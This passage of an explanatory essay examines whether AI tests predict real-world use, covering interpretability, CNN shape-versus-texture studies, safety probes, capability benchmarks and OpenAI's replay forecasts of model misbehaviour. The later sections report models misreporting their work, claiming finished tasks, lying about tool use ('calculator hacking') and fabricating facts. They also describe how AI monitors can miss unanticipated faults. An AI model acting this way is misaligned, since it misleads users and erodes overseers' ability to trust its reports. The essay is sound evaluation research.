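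Some units therefore have a consistent relationship with particular words, but a single collection isn't enough to identify them. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several collections. This helps only if the collections differ in relevant ways. Four collections of edited English sentences, for example, would provide little evidence about how a unit responds to computer code.

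### An attention head that opposed the right answer

Language models also contain attention heads, parts that use earlier words to adjust the prediction of the next one. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied the heads of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences built from templates. In a typical one, John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives some milk to someone, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "John".

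*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a set of heads that copy the right name to the output, and another set that makes the right name less likely. The second set is odd because it works against the correct answer. The paper tentatively suggests that these heads help the model hedge, and so avoid the large penalty for being confidently wrong.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text. They sampled from the predictions that the head affected most. In 80% of the sample, earlier parts of the model were predicting a word that had already appeared in the text, and L10H7 made that word less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely.

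This was not apparent from the templates because their right answer is always a name that has already appeared. A head that discourages copying therefore always seems to do harm in them, even though copying is often a mistake in ordinary text. As with the interacting cell described earlier, the apparent effect depended on the mix of inputs.

The findings from the templated sentences were partly right. L10H7 does lower the model's score for the correct name in those sentences, and the guess about hedging was fairly close, since the head makes the model less overconfident. But the templates could not show the general rule, which covers many words besides names.

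McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's behaviour the rule explains. They first removed the head's direct effect entirely and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Next they removed everything except copy suppression and measured again. If the first change is D<sub>all</sub> and the second is D<sub>rest</sub>, the explained share is

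1 − D<sub>rest</sub>/D<sub>all</sub>

The result was 76.9% on average across the web text and 88.1% in the cases where the head mattered most. This is a much tougher test than finding a pattern in ten sentences, because it also counts the cases that don't fit.

McDougall and colleagues also examined the head's weights directly, which requires no sample of text. For 84.7% of the words and word fragments in GPT-2's vocabulary, the item the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. Neuroscientists have rarely been able to check a description of a cell in this way. But the calculation simplifies the head's inputs, and the team can't say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

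GPT-2 is now outdated, but researchers still use the task with the two names. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that produce an answer. The distance between two circuits was the share of their combined connections found in only one of them, so two circuits that shared 60 out of 100 connections would be 0.4 apart. The circuits clustered by prompt format, although the task was the same throughout. A researcher who uses a single template may therefore find a real circuit and wrongly assume that the model uses it for every version of the task.

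### Whether image networks rely on texture

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues popularised the view that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture. Their evidence was how people and networks classified cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, in which shape and texture match different objects.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the images favoured texture over shape. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it included colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking icons showing the objects' silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

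A network that prefers texture when texture and shape disagree may still rely on shape to recognise ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid of squares and shuffling them, using a three-by-three grid for overall shape and a six-by-six grid for local shape. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained for twenty people and for two versions of ResNet50, a widely used CNN.

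| Weakened cue | People | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But their tests suppressed shape more severely than texture. By their own measures, a typical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling on a six-by-six grid left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffling also created false edges where the squares met. The photographs were natural but hardly representative, since a ResNet50 had already classified most of them with high confidence.

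Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the treatments comparable. They described each image with a fixed set of handcrafted features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is then

1 − J<sub>treated</sub>/J<sub>clean</sub>

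If J falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy when blurring weakened texture than when warping disrupted shape. This is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The matching alone may not explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments. They replaced shuffling with smooth warping, which creates no false edges, and they used an ordinary blur, which removes more of an object's fine edges than the earlier filter did. Even at the settings of their pilot study, before they compared treatments by damage, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy to the blur. The measure of damage also depends on the handcrafted features, and using different features could change how the images are matched.

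A more basic problem with the cue-conflict images is that people and networks often can't recognise what is in them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture.

When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all their usual labels, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters. The usual score is the number of shape matches as a share of the answers that matched either cue, which here would be 4/25, or 16%. When the networks could choose only from the test's own small set of labels, the figures for shape and texture were 20% and 30%, and the same calculation gives 40%. Changing only the available labels therefore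 more than doubles the apparent preference for shape.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, defends the original claim with much simpler stimuli. He trained small networks from scratch to distinguish squares filled with a grating from circles filled with dots. Shape or texture alone was enough to solve the task. When he swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. He attributes this to the design of CNNs, whose small filters favour local detail.

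These stimuli are far cleaner than the hybrid pictures, and they support the claim that networks can rely more on texture than on shape when both are equally informative. They are weaker evidence about photographs, where the two cues are not equally informative. They also do not clearly show that the small filters cause this bias, because a network without such filters showed it too.

Much of the disagreement may be about how to classify the fine detail in an image. Burgert and colleagues count small pieces of contour as local shape, while Kayyam argues that sensitivity to such fragments is not a real grasp of shape. Blurring removes both fine texture and fine contours. The experiments show fairly consistently that older CNNs depend on local detail more than people do, but they don't establish that this detail is texture.

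### Different inputs that a network treats as the same

Constructed inputs can also reveal a problem that photographs do not. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied the logic of the matched-sound experiment to networks for vision and hearing. They adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activity at one stage of a network as a natural image or sound did. The result is called a model metamer, and the network can barely distinguish it from the original at that stage.

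For a toy network that computes only the sum of two pixels, an image with values 3 and 1 has metamers with values 1 and 3, or 4 and 0, because they all sum to 4. A person would easily see the difference. If the real networks discarded the same information as people, people should recognise the networks' metamers as the original object or word.

Metamers from the early stages of the networks were often recognisable to people, but those from the late stages mostly were not, and many looked or sounded like noise. The networks still gave them the same label as the original. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network was ignoring its own particular set of differences. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs made the metamers more recognisable to people, but did not remove the problem.

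A test on ordinary photographs would have missed this, because people and networks label most of those correctly. The metamers are good evidence that a network perceives differently from a person. But they are highly unnatural and users are unlikely to send one, so they don't show how often the difference would cause a mistake in use.

### Probes trained on synthetic examples

The question matters in practice for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A developer might use one to flag conversations in which a user asks for help with an attack. A simple probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of unit activities, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and it raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. This is nearly the same calculation as a receptive field, except that the inputs are unit activities rather than pixels or sound frequencies.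 The weights can depend on the training examples for the same reasons.

Real dangerous requests are rare and often private, so developers commonly have a language model write them. Suppose every dangerous request in the synthetic set is blunt and every harmless one is polite. A probe could then score perfectly on held-out synthetic examples by detecting bluntness, and miss a dangerous request that is worded politely. Recording every unit in the network wouldn't help, because danger and bluntness always occur together in these examples.

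The evidence on how well such probes transfer is mixed. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where serious harm was possible. On several outside datasets, the probes performed well, roughly matching medium-sized language models that used far more computation for the same task. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs performed poorly under some changes that matter in deployment, especially the change from short inputs to long ones.

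These results are compatible if success depends on whether the training examples include the kinds of input the probe will be used on. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) makes a similar argument. On this view, a developer gains more by adding missing kinds of conversation than by writing harder versions of the kinds already included.

"Real" test data in this research is not necessarily production traffic. The comparison datasets in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* include Anthropic-HH, in which paid workers talked to a model, and ToolACE, which is largely machine-generated. Good results on them show that a probe can handle examples from another source, but its error rate with actual users could differ.

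Even a small difference could matter, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If real users' messages are varied enough to push the false-alarm rate up to 1%, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for the same 90 catches, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

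A random sample of production traffic would reveal the higher false-alarm rate fairly quickly. It would be much less useful for measuring how many dangerous conversations the probe misses, since 10,000 conversations would contain only about one dangerous one. The developer would still need constructed examples or a collection of known attacks to measure misses.

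## Whether capability tests predict performance in real use

A capability test measures how well a model can do a task, rather than how often it misbehaves. Capability tests clearly fit the fourth premise of the analogy, that tests use inputs unlike those of deployment. A typical test prompt includes every fact the model needs, asks for one definite thing and allows one reply. Real users forget to mention things, or haven't yet worked out what they want. A programmer's request often concerns a large body of existing code with its own conventions. In real use the model can also ask a question and get an answer. It is harder to establish how much these differences distort the scores.

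### Four explanations for a gap

Suppose a model gets 90% on a test but helps users only 60% of the time. The test inputs may be unrepresentative. The grader may measure the wrong outcome, for example by checking that code runs when the user needed code that colleagues could maintain. Contamination is another possibility: the model saw test items in training and partly remembers the answers. Or the cause may be human factors, such as a user who ignores or misreads good advice. (A model that recognises a test may also behave differently, which is a separate problem.)

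Capability tests can fail to predict performance in real use because of unrepresentative inputs, contamination or human factors. Only the first corresponds to the problem with using tones and gratings in sensory neuroscience. Contamination is more like testing a receptive field model on the data used to fit it. A fact that the user leaves out counts as an input problem because it changes what the model receives, while human factors cover what the user does with the reply.

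### When people ask in their own words

The best-known gap between test performance and real use comes from medicine. In a randomised study separate from their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues had 1,298 members of the public use 2024-generation language models, including GPT-4o, on medical scenarios. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These figures don't show whether people left out symptoms or received the right answer and didn't use it.

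*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how well language models answered questions on their own with how well people answered with a model's help. The study gave GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b a set of 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. It also paid people ten cents per correct answer to answer some questions alone and others while chatting with one of the models.

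When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could reply freely, so changing the answer format removed about half of it without involving users in the test.

On individual questions, the free-text scores correlated at only about 0.45 with the scores of people using the models. Chang and colleagues estimated that the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if both sets of scores had come from the same distribution. That range works like a noise ceiling, so random variation explains little of the mismatch.

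They then looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that a person using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations, the model gave the person the right answer 36% of the time, a wrong answer 21% of the time, and no clear answer 43% of the time. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real prompt was not a close copy of the benchmark question. People often asked a related but ambiguous question that left out a critical fact.

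Human factors therefore explain about a third of these failures. Most of the rest occurred on inputs the benchmark doesn't contain, and they are the closest match in this research to what happened with tones and gratings. The percentages are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 points when the models were tested alone, by 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when people tried the question themselves first. A company choosing between them by benchmark score would have overestimated how much the choice mattered to its users.

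In March 2024, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked 600 people without medical training to read descriptions of real patients' symptoms and choose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and self-care (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025). The participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so no participant could leave one out.

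Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed flat with ChatGPT, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Most people kept their original choice after seeing the advice (73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT). ChatGPT's advice may also have contributed to the flat result, because people recognised fewer of the cases that needed no doctor after reading it.

Experts can have the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians reasoned no better with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model did well alone. But *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments in which people with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of studies, though on average they did slightly worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

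Doctors ask questions when a patient's description is incomplete, and a model can too. In *SymptomAI* (2026), an agent interviewed users about their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses. On 517 cases, the agent's top five included the right diagnosis more often than clinicians' lists did, according to raters who didn't know who wrote each list. This suggests that a model's trouble with incomplete descriptions depends partly on whether it asks for the missing facts, though it doesn't show what users would do with the list.

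### When a model plays the user

Human participants are slow and expensive, so many testers have a second model play the user. For example, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models and reported that performance fell by an average of 39% when the simulated user revealed a task over several turns instead of stating it in full. In May 2026, Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still showed this gap, but they also trained small open models to recover 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

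The size of the drop depends on how realistic the simulated user is. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users in that experiment never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. A real person who asked for a train timetable and got a flight would probably correct the model.

Simulated users can also make a task too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes them as too cooperative and too quick to give complete information. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people from four countries on customer-service tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no fixed adjustment would correct the scores. An agent's success rate changed by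 up to 9 points depending on which model played the user.

In an extreme example, *The Average Patient* (2026) tested agents on simulated psychiatric patients. When the patients were based on real symptom profiles, they lacked 18.8% of the symptoms on a depression questionnaire. An agent that interviewed them was right about 96–98% of the symptoms, while an agent that always reported every symptom was right about 81%. But when the simulator received only a severity level, the patients had practically every symptom, and the test could no longer distinguish the two agents.

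Chang and colleagues tested whether simulated users could predict real users' accuracy on their MMLU questions. With GPT-4o as the model under test, an untrained simulator's accuracy on each question correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.41, lower than the 0.49 for GPT-4o answering alone. After the researchers trained the simulator on real conversations about other questions, the correlation rose to 0.63.

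### The same work under different graders

Software offers a clean way to test an automated grader. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and its grader runs tests on each model's fix. The fix is a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

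METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, much as neuroscientists divide by a noise ceiling, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automated grader, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

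Both graders judged the same code, which the models had written from the same prompts, so unrepresentative inputs can't explain this gap. METR doesn't treat the gap as a hard limit on the models, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the work. Newer models may also do better. Automated tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other valid ones. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked.

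Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) varied the inputs and the answer format separately in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They started from a study reporting that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. They gave that study's 60 basic cases to six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families, in either the original exam-like wording or a patient's wording with the same facts. The table shows how often the models' advice fell within the range the original study counted as correct.

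| Wording of the case | Model chooses a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The more natural wording raised accuracy when the models had to choose a letter and lowered it slightly when they answered freely. On the four clearest emergencies, the models failed 21% of the time when they chose a letter and 50% of the time when they answered the same patient messages freely. In every free-text failure, the graders classed the advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". The models had typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high, but the graders had to reduce this advice to one category.

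The models wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in their advice. The effect can also be in the opposite direction. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it answered freely. Since the patient messages kept every fact, neither experiment tested what happens when patients leave something out.

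Users and experts may also disagree about what counts as a good answer. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), 802 adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment, and clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' own.

### Higher scores and finished work

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a suspension of Claude Fable 5 to test whether a higher benchmark score meant more finished work. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, a US export-control directive led to its suspension for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

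Hua tracked 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other Claude upgrades in 2026, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

This is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the paper's title suggests. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% had been merged by the same people who opened them. A better model could have saved users hours or produced cleaner code without changing the merge rate.

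Hua suspects that developers mostly give models tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the benchmark's inputs would not represent real use. Suppose one real task in 20 is as hard as those in the benchmark, and both models do equally well on the rest. A 10.8-point lead on the benchmark would then shrink to about half a point in daily use, a difference too small for Hua's study to detect. The benchmark would accurately measure performance on hard tasks but poorly predict average performance in daily use.

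Time saved might be a better metric, but it is getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates comparisons of how long tasks take.

Constructed tests can agree fairly well with more realistic ones. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared machine-generated tests for particular occupations with GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and found an average rank correlation of 0.67. Because GDPval is also a test, the correlation is not direct evidence that the machine-generated tests predict usefulness at work.

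### Mathematics problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics is the best example of progress on a constructed test carrying over to real work. The main part of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 300 problems that can take experts hours or days. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that models had solved 57% of them at least once by October 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI announced a new set of open research problems in *FrontierMath* and wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved.

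AI first solved a problem from the new set in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The problem was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson posed in 2019 and had tried several times to settle. By July, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, including on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

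These solutions also help to rule out contamination as the main reason for the rising scores, because a solution that nobody had found can't have been in a model's training data. Contamination was a reasonable suspicion because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes.

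A list of successes doesn't show how often AI fails, since nobody knows how many attempts were made. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave each model the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 per problem, and required proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) in September 2026. Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August 2026. This excluded every problem that AI had already solved, so the low score is consistent with the earlier successes.

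Three features of mathematics probably help its test scores predict performance in real use. A proof is right or wrong by the same standard in a test and in research, the statement of a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, and nobody has to clarify the problem partway through. Even for some unsolved problems, a purpose-built program can check a proposed answer, as Epoch AI's *Open Problems* explains.

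Fixing a bug has these features only in part, because a program can run the tests but the maintainers also care about style and the rest of their code. A patient's first message to a chatbot has almost none of them. This pattern fits the studies, but no one has tested it by varying the three features separately. In mathematics, it applies to solving problems, not to choosing them. Bloom had to pick the 68 from 652 candidates, and a high score on problems someone else chose is little evidence that a model could make that selection well.

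## Replaying real conversations to forecast a model's misbehaviour

In safety testing, a developer usually wants to know how often a new model will help with something dangerous, or mislead someone about its work, once people are using it. The developer could measure this from a random sample of the model's production traffic, but before release the only traffic available is from previous models. In deployment simulation, a method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, the new model writes fresh replies in real conversations that people had with the previous one.

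### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, they keep only the conversation up to and including it. The new model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close to the real product as the researchers can arrange.

Suppose someone sent the old model six messages about a trip, and the fourth is picked at random. The new model receives the first four messages and the old model's first three replies, then writes the fourth reply. The fifth and sixth messages can't be used, because the user wrote them after seeing the old model's fourth reply, which the new model's reply replaces. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

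Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any important ones to their list, choose a grader for each item, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the share flagged there with the forecast. The graders have to stay the same, because a stricter one would raise the measured rate even if the model behaved as forecast.

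A failure rate is still the sum of P(x)f(x) over all inputs. The forecast is

Σ P<sub>old</sub>(x) f<sub>new</sub>(x)

and the rate after release is

Σ P<sub>new</sub>(x) f<sub>new</sub>(x)

where P<sub>old</sub> and P<sub>new</sub> are the input distributions of the two models, and f<sub>new</sub>(x) is the new model's probability of failing on input x. Only P comes from the old model. If the replay reproduces f<sub>new</sub> perfectly, the forecast is exact as long as people use the new model the way they used the old one. It can go wrong if the new model's abilities attract new kinds of request.

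This design avoids many of the problems with ordinary test prompts. People wrote the messages for their own purposes, each kind of message appears about as often as it did in recent use, and GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 types of fault. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and most of the other nine involved misleading the user, for example by claiming to have finished a task. All were rare. The most common one in GPT-5.4's traffic, presenting something as fact when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise, appeared in about 3 replies per 1,000.

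The sample of OpenAI's traffic left out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI's own employees, conversations with file attachments, and everything sent through the programming interface or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, and the effect of leaving out those chats is unknown.

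### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast for a release decision is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, for 27 cases in total.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right |
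|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The replay did much better on the large changes, which matter most, while both methods were close to chance on the small ones. But nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so 74% is a fairer guide to how far a developer could have trusted a predicted rise or fall in these categories.

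Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses on large changes were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. This is a real weakness in a test that has become too easy for the models. But where both methods predicted a direction, replaying real conversations was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a narrower lead than 92% against 54%.

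The replay also forecasts actual rates. Williams and colleagues measured its errors by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

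Across 60 pairs of fault and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next, so even a crude forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4's 20 faults, the rates that Williams and colleagues published give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay, and about 0.87 for repeating the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

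Repeating the old rates was in fact the hardest rival to beat. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the real outcome. If graders flag K of N replies, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The replay had a lower penalty than unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average penalty was no lower, so the result did not support the hypothesis that the replay would do better (p = 0.66).

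Common faults and large underestimates strongly affect this score. The replay did very well on lying about tools, forecasting 198 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 207 and the old rate was 65. It did badly on fabricated facts, where its forecast of 127 was further from the actual rate of 322 than the old rate of 268 was. Those two results nearly cancel out, and most of the remaining difference comes from calculator hacking.

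GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and when a rate barely changes, the old rate is already a good forecast. On the simpler measure, the factor by which a forecast was off, the replay was more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A method for detecting change should do well on the first group, but a developer who used the replay for every fault would have made some good forecasts worse.

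The timing of the forecasts affects how much weight they deserve. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the replay more realistic and registered their final GPT-5.4 forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

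After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes in their figures, although each correction made the replay look worse. The p-value for the replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts in forecasting rates rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer describe that result as confirmatory. They deserve credit for publishing this, and for tables detailed enough for readers to find the weak points. But they work at OpenAI and tested the company's method on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the check without the private traffic.

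The check would also miss some errors, because the same graders, which are OpenAI models, produce both the forecast and the real rate. If a grader misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both times, and the two figures will still agree. Many of the graders also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and would become less reliable if that reasoning stopped showing what the model intended.

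### Errors from the replay environment

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

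To find the cause of such errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own traffic. This gives a third rate, which splits the error into two parts:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / real rate)

The first part compares replays of old and new conversations with the same model, so it measures the change in what users send. The second compares a replay with real use on the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithful the replay is. If old conversations raise the rate by half and an unfaithful replay cuts it to a third, the forecast will be half the real rate (1.5 × ⅓). The two parts can also cancel, which makes a forecast look more reliable than it is.

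The largest errors came mainly from the second part. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

The replay went wrong even though the opening messages were natural, much as an anaesthetised animal's neurons may respond abnormally to a natural sound. A tester has to reproduce the system's working conditions as well as its users' messages.

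Traffic also changes while a model is in use. For the typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions during the same weeks may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues drew openings from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

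### Looking for faults nobody has listed

The replay can also turn up problems that testers didn't think of. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they ran their audit on a replay for that model, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This is a single success, though, because the researchers knew of no other significant new fault in ChatGPT traffic during the period, and the behaviour was fairly common in that model.

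For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of fault, so the team concluded that no such fault occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000 conversations. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and very rarely fewer than ten times. But the conclusion assumes that the audit catches every new fault that appears at least ten times.

A related test gives some reason for caution about that assumption. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to rate misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly look at cases rated 3 or 4. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, researchers removed the description of one type of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a fault nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least 2, but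 fewer than half of them reached 3. It would have flagged most of them as minor, so human reviewers might never have seen them.

A replay stops at the model's reply, so it also loses a useful clue, the user's reaction. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the model's code deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained.

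### Simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. Replaying a coding agent's session is harder, because the agent may make hundreds of calls to software tools, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving the new model access to live systems would be dangerous, because the model might cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

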